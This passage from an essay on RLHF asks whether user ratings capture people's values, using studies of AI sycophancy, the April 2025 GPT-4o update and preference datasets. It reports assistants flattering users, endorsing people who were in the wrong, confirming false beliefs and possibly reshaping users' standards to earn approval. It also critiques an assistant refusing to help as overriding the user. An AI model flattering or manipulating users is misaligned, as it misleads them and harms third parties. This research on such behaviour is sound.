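The developer in this example sincerely wants to help her, and the harm comes entirely from treating her behaviour as her preference. But the model is not evidence of how often this happens with real assistants. People write their own prompts, so they are less likely to chat automatically than to scroll automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume, without argument, that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual preferences.

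### Engagement ranking on Twitter

Research on social media offers a precedent. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm selected for users with those in a reverse-chronological feed. The algorithm amplified emotionally charged tweets hostile to the other political side, which users said made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets it chose for them.

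The researchers also explored ranking tweets by what users said they wanted. This reduced the angry, partisan and hostile content, but it may also have reinforced users' existing opinions. Asking people what they want can therefore correct for some clicks they regret, but they may still ask for content that agrees with them.

### Assistants that agree too much

Sycophancy is the clearest test of whether approval in the moment differs from endorsement on reflection in AI feedback, because flattery is pleasant immediately but its harms usually come later.

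Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how common sycophancy was in AI models. Across 11 models, AI responses endorsed users' actions about 50% more than human responses did. The researchers also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, all from writers whom readers had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of these cases.

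They then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people read about a dispute and imagined being the person who had asked for advice. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned participants to sycophantic or non-sycophantic responses. On seven-point scales, people who received sycophantic responses felt more in the right, by 2.04 points in the imagined dispute and 1.04 in their own. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45 and 0.49 points. Yet they rated the responses 9% higher in quality in both experiments, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

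A developer who trained on those ratings would reward the sycophantic model. But the experiments do not show that participants would have changed their ratings on reflection, because nobody asked them again. In the first experiment, the evidence that sycophancy misled people is that Reddit readers had taken the other side. In the second, no outsider had judged the participants' own conflicts, and some participants may have been right.

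The results also depend on what the sycophantic response is compared with. In the first experiment, the non-sycophantic response sided with the readers who thought the person was wrong, so part of the difference may come from its criticism of that person. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one that presented several perspectives. In their study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic assistant did not make people blame the other party more or consider the other party's perspective less.

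In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled assistants: one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged their views. When asked which they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than others to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

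This is a modest majority. The sycophantic assistant was also designed to affirm people's views whether or not those views deserved it. Someone with a sensible plan who picks an assistant that supports it has not necessarily made a mistake.

The same team tracked 1,364 people for three weeks. One group had no AI conversations, while the others discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant. Users of the sycophantic assistant consistently found their conversations more helpful than users of the other two did, and they felt increasingly understood. They also reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social lives than users of the neutral assistant (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people.

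People did not think worse of the sycophantic assistant after three weeks of experience with it. A later rating is not necessarily more reflective. The drop in social satisfaction appears only when researchers compare the two groups, so an individual user could hardly have noticed it and taken it into account.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

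*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It acknowledges that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to go with the users' approval over the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

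In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. It also promised users more control, including a choice of default personalities.

The episode is good evidence that momentary approval can mislead a developer, but weaker evidence that thumbs-up ratings caused the problem. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and nobody outside the company has been able to test the effect of each change. OpenAI also monitored user feedback, among other signals, in the two days before it reversed the update. People may enjoy one flattering reply but dislike constant flattery, which they can discover only by using the assistant for a while.

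### How users rated conversations they might regret

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring regret. The researchers, some of them at Anthropic, used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's assistant, for ones that could disempower users. A conversation could do this by distorting users' beliefs about reality, replacing their value judgements with the assistant's, or leading them into actions that do not fit their values. In one pattern, the assistant wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word. Severe cases were rare. The most common, distortion of beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

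The team then applied the same classifiers to more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms had a higher thumbs-up rate than interactions overall.

The ratings differed when the conversation contained signs that the harm had actually happened. The share of thumbs up was well below average when users had apparently acted on the assistant's words or adopted its value judgements. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent messages that the assistant had drafted or helped to write, and many regretted it, with remarks such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". But the share was still above average when users had apparently come to believe something false.

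This is what one would expect if people approve of such conversations until they learn the consequences. But the low ratings are less informative than they seem, because the classifiers often identified harmful actions from users' expressions of regret. Someone who has just written "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to click thumbs up. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and few users rate anything. The researchers could not find out how the same people would have rated a different response.

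The high ratings for responses that confirm false beliefs do not have this problem, and they show a limit of waiting for people to reconsider. Someone who still believes in a conspiracy that the assistant confirmed has nothing to regret, so her later verdict would be as favourable and as badly informed as her first.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the favourable ratings may mean either that short-term approval is a poor guide to people's interests or that people have a lasting desire to defer to someone else. If a user would, on reflection, still want the assistant to write her messages, her thumbs up matches her considered preference, even if the researchers find her choice worrying.

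### Evidence that people do not want ever more agreement

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found much less reason for concern. They gave each of 1,500 people ten decisions from a set of 30, including how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and how to interpret evidence. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made their decision after talking to an ordinary chatbot, after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic, or without talking to anyone.

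The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the participant's initial leaning than against it. Yet talking to it moved people away from their initial leanings, bringing opposing groups closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. It also improved accuracy on questions with correct answers. Of the 249 researchers who had predicted the results, 82.3% expected the opposite effect. The chatbot probably helped because even a one-sided reply contains useful facts and some counterarguments. The more sycophantic chatbot did not have this benefit, but it did not push people further apart than having no chatbot.

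Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also less willing to use it again, although the evidence for this last result is weak (p < 0.10). The researchers suggest that existing models may already be about as agreeable as people want, but do not conclude that people dislike sycophancy.

This is compatible with the 54.6% who chose the sycophantic assistant. The study behind that figure compared an agreeable assistant with neutral and challenging ones, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an agreeable chatbot with an even more agreeable one. Approval may rise with agreement up to a point and then fall. The subject probably matters too, since people have less pride at stake when dividing money between shares and bonds than when explaining why they haven't spoken to a sister.

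People may also value having their perspective acknowledged, which can look like sycophancy even when the reply still disagrees with them. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) used posts from the same kind of Reddit forum and replies that told the poster they were in the wrong. A language model rewrote each reply to acknowledge the poster's perspective while keeping the verdict. On a seven-point scale, the 200 participants rated rewritten human replies 1.50 points higher than the originals, but rewritten AI replies only 0.13 points higher.

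Common measures of sycophancy also scored the rewritten replies higher, even though those replies still said the writer was wrong. Some studies may therefore have counted courtesy as flattery. But the participants were judging replies to other people, and may have found it easier to welcome criticism that wasn't aimed at them.

### How much preference data reward agreement

If annotators generally preferred flattery, the more agreeable response should win in most preference datasets, even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta tested this on three public datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They used a language model to judge whether each claim a user made was valid and how strongly each response agreed with it. On 299 examples, the model's judgements of inappropriate agreement matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the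 time.

The table gives results for Anthropic's HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (votes from the website later called LMArena), and Community Alignment. The last two rows show how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both were equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
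| Preferred response was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Lead when the user made a valid factual claim | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Lead when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

On average, the preference for agreement was weak, and it was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter. The large exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters favoured agreement most when users were wrong about a moral question or a personal relationship. Researchers worry most about this kind of request, and the voters there were ordinary users asking their own questions.

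*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) concluded that preference datasets do reward sycophancy. A later version of that analysis also found only small differences between preferred and rejected responses, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis.

A small difference in the labels can still have a large effect after training. In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the comparisons where the two differed in agreeableness, or odds of 1.43 to one. If two responses differed only in agreeableness, RLHF with a penalty τ of 0.1 would turn these odds into about 35 to one. Real responses differ in many ways, and the less agreeable one is often more accurate, so the true effect could be much smaller.

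Sharma and colleagues tested this on a working reward model. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering responses and used the model to pick the best of up to 32 responses to each. The chosen responses were about as disempowering as the average response, so the model neither strongly favored such responses nor discouraged them.

Sycophancy can also come from sources other than labels. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a matching profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models, with no new training. Rubrics can also increase sycophancy. The team trained a small model with an AI judge whose criteria emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. That model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with those values played down.

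### When the assistant changes what people want

All these comparisons assume that people judge by the same standards when they reflect as when they clicked. An assistant may change those standards. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 adults in the United States to write advice for people facing real dilemmas and to complete a standard questionnaire about their values. Before writing about the second of three dilemmas, some participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had instructed the models to help participants think without recommending a decision or promoting any value. The other participants read a fixed list of considerations that the same models had produced.

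People who had talked to a model then gave personal values, such as achievement, more priority relative to social ones than the group that had only read the list did. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. It had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which everyone considered without AI.

People usually rate a response during or just after a conversation, when a temporary shift in their values is strongest, so the label may reflect priorities that the conversation produced. Ratings of the assistant would probably not reveal this problem, because participants' opinions of the models did not predict how far their values moved.

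Larger changes could build up over months of use. Suppose the café owner rates her assistant out of 10 each month. A frank assistant leaves her standards as they are and gets 8 every time. A flattering one gets 4 in the first month, because she still wants the truth, but she learns to enjoy praise and gives it 10 every month after that. The totals are equal at 24 after three months, and after a year the flattering assistant leads by 114 to 96. Training an assistant to maximise a year of approval would therefore favour changing her standards, while training it on the first month alone would not. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction could create a new problem, unless the company can tell whether users are more satisfied because the assistant serves them better or because it has lowered their standards.

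When an assistant can change a person's preferences, its help could be judged by the preferences she had before the change or by those she has afterwards. If the earlier preferences decide, the assistant should never help her acquire a taste or outgrow a prejudice that she now holds, but if the later ones decide, it can earn approval by changing her until she approves. Micah Carroll and colleagues analysed this problem in a 2024 paper on AI alignment when people's reward functions can change. They compared eight ways of defining alignment for such people, and found that each either permitted influence that people might not want or was so cautious that it ruled out useful help.

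Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose judging how a person changes from one self to the other instead of choosing between the two. They describe preferences as layered, from passing wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values, and argue that interaction shapes every layer. In their view, a system should influence people only in ways that are coherent, grounded in evidence, free of manipulation and open to the person's endorsement. The café owner's new taste for praise would fail this test if the assistant had cultivated it without her knowledge, while a taste for frank criticism would pass if she had developed it on purpose by asking for harsher feedback each week.

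The proposal is a framework and has not been tested in an experiment. It also only partly avoids the problem of authority, since somebody must decide when influence counts as manipulation, and the person's own endorsement may be a product of the same influence. Its main advantage is that developers can investigate how a change came about, for example by checking whether the assistant withheld relevant facts, whereas no amount of data could show whether the earlier or the later self is the real one.

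### Whether overriding present choices is paternalism

The café owner asked for an opinion and chose the reply she liked. A developer who trains the assistant to be franker than that reply seems to be overriding her choice for her own good, which is paternalism. The objection is especially strong here because nobody can observe a considered preference directly, so a company could defend almost any policy by claiming that users would approve of it if they thought harder.

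Reflection can also be biased. The marketing researchers Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan reported in 2006 that people's regret about choosing work over pleasure grew with time, while regret about indulgence faded. An assistant trained on people's judgments ten years after a choice might therefore be more indulgent than one trained on their judgments the next morning. Kleinberg and colleagues' assumption that the reflective self is the real one needs a defence, as Watson already suggested in his question to Frankfurt.

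Part of the defence is that training on momentary approval is not neutral either. A developer has to reward something, and rewarding clicks counts only what people prefer in the moment. In the café case, the woman had also said she wanted honest feedback. An assistant that follows this request over her later click is acting on her own instruction, as a friend would be if she had asked him beforehand to talk her out of buying things when she was upset. This defence works only if she gave the instruction and can withdraw it.

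It also matters whether the assistant warns the user or stops her. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that a passer-by may hold back a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, and the man understands the risk, the passer-by should warn him and let him decide. A reply that mentions the rent is a warning, and she can still sign the lease. An assistant that refused to help with the application until she found cheaper premises would be holding her back. Sharma and colleagues caution developers who want to protect people from their own choices that an assistant risks disempowering a user if it replaces her value judgements with its own, even with good intentions. They make an exception for people in acute crisis, whose immediate safety should come first.

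Some reasons for resisting sycophancy are not paternalistic. Cheng and colleagues found that flattered participants were less willing to apologise, which can also harm the person who would have received the apology. A developer can object to that result on the other person's behalf, whatever the participant would say on reflection.

The objection holds in other cases. Suppose the café owner writes that she knows the rent is too high, has already decided to look elsewhere, and wants some encouragement this evening before she starts again. She has the relevant information and endorses her wish for encouragement. An assistant that repeated the warning would override both her momentary preference and her considered one.

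## Why a preference is not yet a value

The café owner who wants encouragement this evening has an informed, stable and considered preference. She knows that her rent is too high, would ask for the same thing tomorrow and endorses her own wish. The fourth premise also requires her preference to represent a value, a standard by which she judges what is good or right. She may have no such standard in mind and just be tired. Another woman might choose the same comforting reply because she believes that people who have admitted a mistake deserve kindness. Both women would produce the same label, but only the second would be expressing a value.

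In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in detail against treating preferences as values. They call the approach they oppose "preferentist". Its supporters model people as roughly maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, treat this as the standard of rationality, and conclude that an AI system is aligned when it satisfies the preferences of its user or of people in general. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences omit people's reasons, that some values cannot be compared on a single scale, that rational agents need not maximise expected utility, and that an assistant should follow norms suited to its role.

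### The reasons behind a choice

A preference only ranks one option above another. Even the ranking is ambiguous, since it can mean that a person tends to choose the first option, likes it more or judges it better overall. Philosophers call such a concept "thin", in contrast to "thick" concepts such as "honest", "cruel" and "funny", which both describe and evaluate.

A developer needs to know the reasons behind a preference to predict what people would want in a new case. The woman who chose the gentle reply because she was tired may want the frank one again tomorrow morning. The woman who chose it because she believes in kindness after a mistake would want the same treatment for her business partner, but perhaps not for someone who still thinks the rent is affordable. A developer cannot tell from one label which of these predictions is right.

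Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. The person first evaluates each reply by separate standards, such as honesty and kindness. She then weighs these judgements against each other for her situation, if she can. Finally, she chooses. Her preference forms only at the second stage, so a developer who starts with it doesn't have the separate judgements behind it.

Concepts such as honesty and kindness are hard to reduce to features of the text whose weights a reward model could learn. To judge whether a reply is helpful, for example, a reader has to work out what the person is trying to achieve and whether the reply brings her closer to it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that language models may have learned roughly how people use such words. A reward model built from a language model might therefore recover some of the reasons behind people's choices, given many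 varied comparisons, but it would still combine those reasons into a single number.

Researchers who want to collect values directly need a more practical definition. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines values as criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. The café owner might look for a reply that mentions the rent, but only because it helps her avoid a bad lease. If she also wants people she relies on to tell her the truth, whether or not it saves her money, that criterion is a value.

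### A small improvement to the frank reply

Suppose the café owner thinks carefully about the two replies and prefers neither. It is natural to conclude that they are equally good. Philosophers test this conclusion with the small-improvement argument:

1. She does not prefer the frank reply to the comforting one, or the comforting one to the frank one.
2. Somebody improves the frank reply slightly by adding the name of a street with cheaper premises. She prefers the improved version to the original.
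3. If the original frank reply and the comforting reply were equally good, the improved version would have to be better than the comforting one.
4. She still has no preference between the improved version and the comforting reply.
5. So the original replies were not equally good, and neither was better.

Philosophers call two such options incommensurable. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, warns that the word covers "a jumble of loosely related ideas", but the meaning used here is common. Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, points out that no pair of numbers can represent the relation between such options. If the frank and comforting replies get equal rewards, any reward that puts the improved frank reply above the original must also put it above the comforting one.

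The same problem can appear in noisy data. Suppose annotators choose the original frank reply over the comforting one 50% of the time, and the improved frank reply over the original 95% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model sets the first reward gap to zero and the second to ln 19, about 2.94, so it predicts that the improved reply will beat the comforting one 95% of the time. If annotators actually choose the improved reply over the comforting one 55% of the time, no set of rewards can fit all three results.

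Scoring candour and warmth separately would avoid this. Suppose the original frank reply gets 8 for candour and 3 for warmth, the improved version gets 9 and 3, and the comforting reply gets 3 and 8. If one reply counts as better only when it scores at least as high on both qualities and higher on one, the improved version beats the original but not the comforting reply. The comforting reply doesn't beat the improved version either, so the assistant still needs another way to choose which one to send her.

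Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the argument may show only that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is when applied to a man with thinning hair. Or one reply may be better for the café owner, but she cannot tell which. She may also rank the replies clearly each time but give warmth more weight on some days than others, which would produce the 55% result without any incommensurable values.

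If "better" is vague, several sets of rewards are equally defensible, and the developer's choice among them is arbitrary. If she lacks the relevant knowledge, a correct ranking exists, but the developer cannot infer it from her label. If her priorities vary, the developer needs a model that accounts for her mood or situation. None of these explanations supports treating one reward as an exact measure of what she values.

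Because RLHF magnifies small majorities, it can also turn a lack of preference into a strong tendency. If 55 out of 100 undecided annotators happen to pick the comforting reply, and the penalty τ is 0.1, an assistant that was equally likely to give either reply before training will end up choosing the comforting one about seven times as often as the other. This hardly matters for two polite endings to an email, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry about choices such as a career, where a system that always ranks the options could steer people before they have formed a preference.

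### Whether a rational person must rank everything

A preferentist might reply that a fully rational person would have no such gaps, so a developer who fills them in is only completing that person's ranking. Expected utility theory seems to support this. In its standard form, anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if maximising the probability-weighted average of some numerical utility. One of the axioms, completeness, requires a person comparing any two options to prefer one or treat them as equally good.

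The usual argument for completeness is that a trader could exploit anyone who violates it. Suppose the café owner has the improved frank reply. The trader offers to swap it for the comforting one, and she agrees because she has no preference between them. He then offers to swap that for the original frank reply, and again she has no reason to refuse. She ends up with a worse version of the reply she started with.

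Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that she can avoid this loss by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. She would then refuse the second swap without having to rank frankness against comfort. Johan Gustafsson, who defends completeness, relies on the principle that only the options still ahead of a person should affect what is rational to choose. Under that principle, the reply she gave up should no longer matter. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues side with Thornley and note that many decision theorists do not think rationality requires completeness.

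Even a complete and consistent ranking may not express anything worth promoting. A man who consistently prefers to see his neighbour's shop fail satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory as well as one who wants it to succeed. Both men can use the theory to work out how to pursue their aims, but not to decide whether those aims are good.

### Adaptive preferences and commitments

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in 1983 to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by unconsciously lowering their wants to match what they can get. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to be content with less. Martha Nussbaum later described women in Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but showed no anger about it until a government programme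 taught them to expect better.

An adaptive preference can satisfy the first three premises. Suppose banks have always turned the café owner down, and she prefers a reply that tells her to forget the loan and sell cakes from home. She is calm, knows the interest rates and would choose the same reply next year. An assistant trained on many labels like hers might encourage other women to expect as little as she does. Gabriel (2020) warns in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that AI could learn entrenched discrimination from such preferences.

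Outsiders can easily mistake a modest ambition for one damaged by a lack of options. A woman who prefers a smaller business run from home may like working there, or may have judged her chances correctly. A developer could ask whether she would still prefer it if a bank offered her a loan. Her answer would help, but if she has lived with few options, she may not be able to imagine what she would want with more, and information about interest rates would not settle the matter either.

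Amartya Sen also objected to inferring preferences from choices alone. His 1977 essay *Rational Fools* describes a different gap between preference and value. If hearing about torture makes a person feel sick, and she acts to stop it, Sen calls her motive sympathy, because her own well-being is involved. If hearing about it does not make her feel worse off, but she thinks torture is wrong and is ready to act against it, he calls her motive commitment. Someone acting from commitment may knowingly choose something that makes her worse off.

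An annotator can act from commitment too. She might dislike the frank reply and still choose it because she thinks an adviser owes people the truth. Her label would then be better evidence of one of her values than of what pleases her. Another annotator might choose the same reply because she enjoys bluntness. To tell them apart, a developer would have to ask for their reasons or see what they choose when bluntness and truth conflict.

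### What else an assistant could aim at

Gabriel compares several possible targets for AI alignment, starting with systems that serve one person. In the café case, they would work roughly as follows:

| Target | What the assistant does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | It gives an opinion of the plan, exactly as she asked. | A literal answer can miss what she wanted. |
| Expressed intentions | It works out that she wants to know whether to sign the lease. | Her intentions may be misinformed or harmful. |
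| Revealed preferences | It gives the kind of reply she usually chooses. | People choose things that harm them, want to control others and adapt to deprivation. |
| Informed preferences | It gives the reply she would choose if she were informed and reasoned well. | Somebody has to correct her actual preferences, and an informed person can still have cruel aims. |
| Interests | It protects her savings, health and independence. | What is best for her may not be what she ought to do. |
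| Values | It does what it morally ought to do, by her standards or society's. | People disagree about morality. |

The targets often coincide, as they usually do when a user asks for a cake recipe. When they conflict, Gabriel favours values, specifically principles that combine elements of the other targets and that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair.

He also argues that no amount of data about people's choices can determine the right principles, because such data show what people do or believe, and people can be mistaken about what they ought to do. A developer who learns from a moral expert has to decide who is an expert, and one who learns from the public has to decide whether to include everyone's behaviour. Both decisions require moral judgement before training begins.

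### The values people want in an assistant

The values a person lives by may differ from the ones she wants an assistant to follow. A vegetarian may be happy for an assistant to give her neighbour a recipe for beef stew. People can also expect more of an assistant than of themselves, as when someone who tells white lies objects to a chatbot that does. PRISM participants considered a model's accuracy much more important than whether it reflected their own values.

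Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose aligning AI systems with norms suited to their roles. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should behave as a good assistant would. They suggest four norms for the latter:

- It does not assume that it knows what a person wants, or that a preference from one situation applies in another.
- When the options are hard to compare, it helps the person choose without pretending to know which is best.
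- It respects the values behind her requests and lets them change without manipulating them.
- It respects other people, which may mean refusing to help her harm them.

They argue that current training already works partly this way. When a developer asks annotators which response is more truthful or follows instructions better, the annotators judge how good each response is as a response of a particular kind. A pacifist can likewise judge which of two knives is the better weapon without wanting either. The resulting labels are evidence about a standard, even if the developer calls them human preferences.

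In the café case, an accountant who ignored the rent would be doing a bad job, but a friend she had asked for encouragement might not be. People use the same assistant as both, so its role doesn't fully determine which norms apply, and someone has to decide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate the norms. Where that is impractical, they favor using norms that people would hypothetically agree on. But a company could claim hypothetical agreement as easily as it could claim to follow people's considered preferences, since nobody can observe either.

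### What remains of the case for preferences

Someone can accept that preferences are not values and still have good reasons to train on them. The first is respect for people's authority over their own lives. When the café owner accepts less candour in return for comfort, she is deciding how to spend her own evening. A developer who ignores her choice in favour of the "real" value behind it may be imposing his own view of what she should care about.

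Preferences can also concern more than a person's own pleasure. Someone can prefer that an assistant tell her neighbour the truth, refuse to help her cheat, or treat strangers fairly. On this broad view, Sen's committed person does prefer the honest option, all things considered. Sen's distinction is a serious problem for anyone who equates satisfying preferences with making people better off, but less of a problem for a developer who treats preferences as evidence of moral judgement.

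Finally, a preference can be good evidence of a value without being identical to it, as a fever is evidence of an infection. If annotators keep choosing honest replies even when they are shorter, colder or less flattering, the best explanation may be that the annotators value honesty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that preferences can serve as this kind of evidence. They also consider a single reward adequate for narrow tasks in which people readily trade one quality against another, such as planning a trip or checking mathematics homework.

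Much of their critique still holds despite this defence. Their point about missing reasons applies to any single label, though a developer can recover some reasons by collecting varied comparisons. Their point about incommensurable values matters mainly when two replies are good in different ways, and in those cases it is a strong argument against relying on one number. The dispute over expected utility matters less here, because a developer can learn from annotators' choices without assuming that they rank everything. The proposal for role-based norms convincingly describes how annotators use guidelines, but it does not specify who should write them.

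The fourth premise is therefore false if it means that every considered preference represents a value. A more reasonable, weaker version is that a label is some evidence of a value when the annotator was judging by that value and further comparisons make other explanations for the label unlikely.

### How alignment papers define values

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for aligning AI with values. Technical papers have been slow to reflect it. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment. They started from four influential papers on training with human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept those that dealt with values more than in passing. At least two of them then read each paper they kept and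 answered a set of questions about it.

| Finding | Share of papers | Agreement between readers | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not define or describe values | 79% | 75.1% | 0.22 |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 85.5% | 0.47 |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84.2% | 0.37 |
| Does not say whose values it means | 91% | 80.1% | 0.30 |
| Treats values as static | 53% | 51.0% | 0.13 |

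Like Krippendorff's alpha, Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. It tends to be low when nearly all papers get the same answer, so the first four findings are sounder than their kappas suggest. The finding on static values is weak because the readers disagreed almost half the time. They settled only some of these disagreements by discussion.

The choice of papers also favoured the main result, because studies that cite the founding work on RLHF are likely to use preferences. The 82% therefore cannot describe all research on AI and values. The sample also ends in 2024. Still, it is striking that roughly four in five of these papers, which are about aligning AI with values, did not explain what values are.

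Smart and colleagues go further and argue that anyone who optimises preferences is committed to believing that values are individual, static and reducible to one scale. This does not follow, because an engineer can use a single reward as a rough tool without believing that it captures human values. The InstructGPT paper, one of the four founding papers, said that its method aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly its labellers and researchers, rather than with any broader notion of human values.

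### Aligning AI to aspirations

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, reject preferences as a target because they think even coherent and sincerely held preferences can damage a society. They cite a survey in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. They regard such attitudes as rational adaptations to corrupt institutions, and argue that an assistant trained to share them would help keep those institutions in place.

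They propose training AI to meet a fixed "floor", which they say reflects what people want from AI when they think about it. It consists of one objective and three constraints:

- Competence is the objective. The assistant should solve the user's problem, judged by results where possible, such as whether her business survives.
- Factual accuracy is a constraint, which developers can check with forecasting scores and tests of whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right.
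- Honesty forbids the assistant to assert what it represents as false. One test is whether the confidence it expresses matches its internal probabilities.
- Lawfulness forbids it to help with acts such as bribery or fabricating evidence.

Honesty has to be a constraint because a lie can sometimes produce a better result. An assistant that cared only about the café owner's savings might exaggerate the danger of the lease to scare her away from it. Under this proposal, it could choose its emphasis and timing carefully but could not deceive her. If no useful answer satisfies all three constraints, it should decline.

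Above the floor, the assistant would adapt to users. It would follow local conventions and respect disagreements that no external test can settle, such as whether family duty matters more than personal ambition. These can include disagreements about which results matter. The café owner may care more about working for herself than about profit, and Kazeev and Phan would judge the advice by her goal.

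The floor is attractive for questions with checkable answers, where the evidence that people reward confident errors and flattery is strongest. It is less suited to the moral cases that Kazeev and Phan use to argue for it. They say, for example, that such commitments keep an AI from endorsing caste segregation. But an assistant could help a family find a spouse of the same caste without stating a falsehood or breaking a law. Kazeev and Phan define the rule of law as predictable and uniform application, so a harsh law applied to everyone could satisfy it. Excluding such cases would require further values, such as equality, for which they offer no external test.

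Kazeev and Phan also have to explain who decides what people aspire to. Their paper is an argument and reports no new study of what people want. PRISM participants rated accuracy highly, which supports part of the floor but doesn't show that they think accuracy should override everything else. Kazeev and Phan suggest that developers publish the floor with their reasons and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. They see no need for a new institution, because benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already set such standards in practice. That would give benchmark writers a great deal of power, and a right to challenge a standard is weaker than a vote on it.

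Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected negotiate the standards. Kazeev and Phan object that if many of those people accept bribery or discrimination, a fair negotiation could endorse both. They acknowledge that their own choice of minimum standards comes from a particular tradition, but deny that preference data are more democratic. In their view, aligning AI with "aggregate preference" in practice means aligning it with whichever people the annotation budget happened to cover.

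## Whose values the labels carry

Kazeev and Phan's complaint about the annotation budget challenges the fifth premise, that annotators are people whose values should count in deciding how an assistant behaves. Other people's values also enter the labels. Suppose a developer sends two replies to the café owner's request to 40 strangers. Before that, somebody picked her request out of many, selected the replies, wrote the guidelines and hired the strangers. Afterward, somebody will combine the strangers' verdicts. Each of these decisions can change which reply wins.

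### How OpenAI labelled data for InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, is old but unusually detailed. It describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI.

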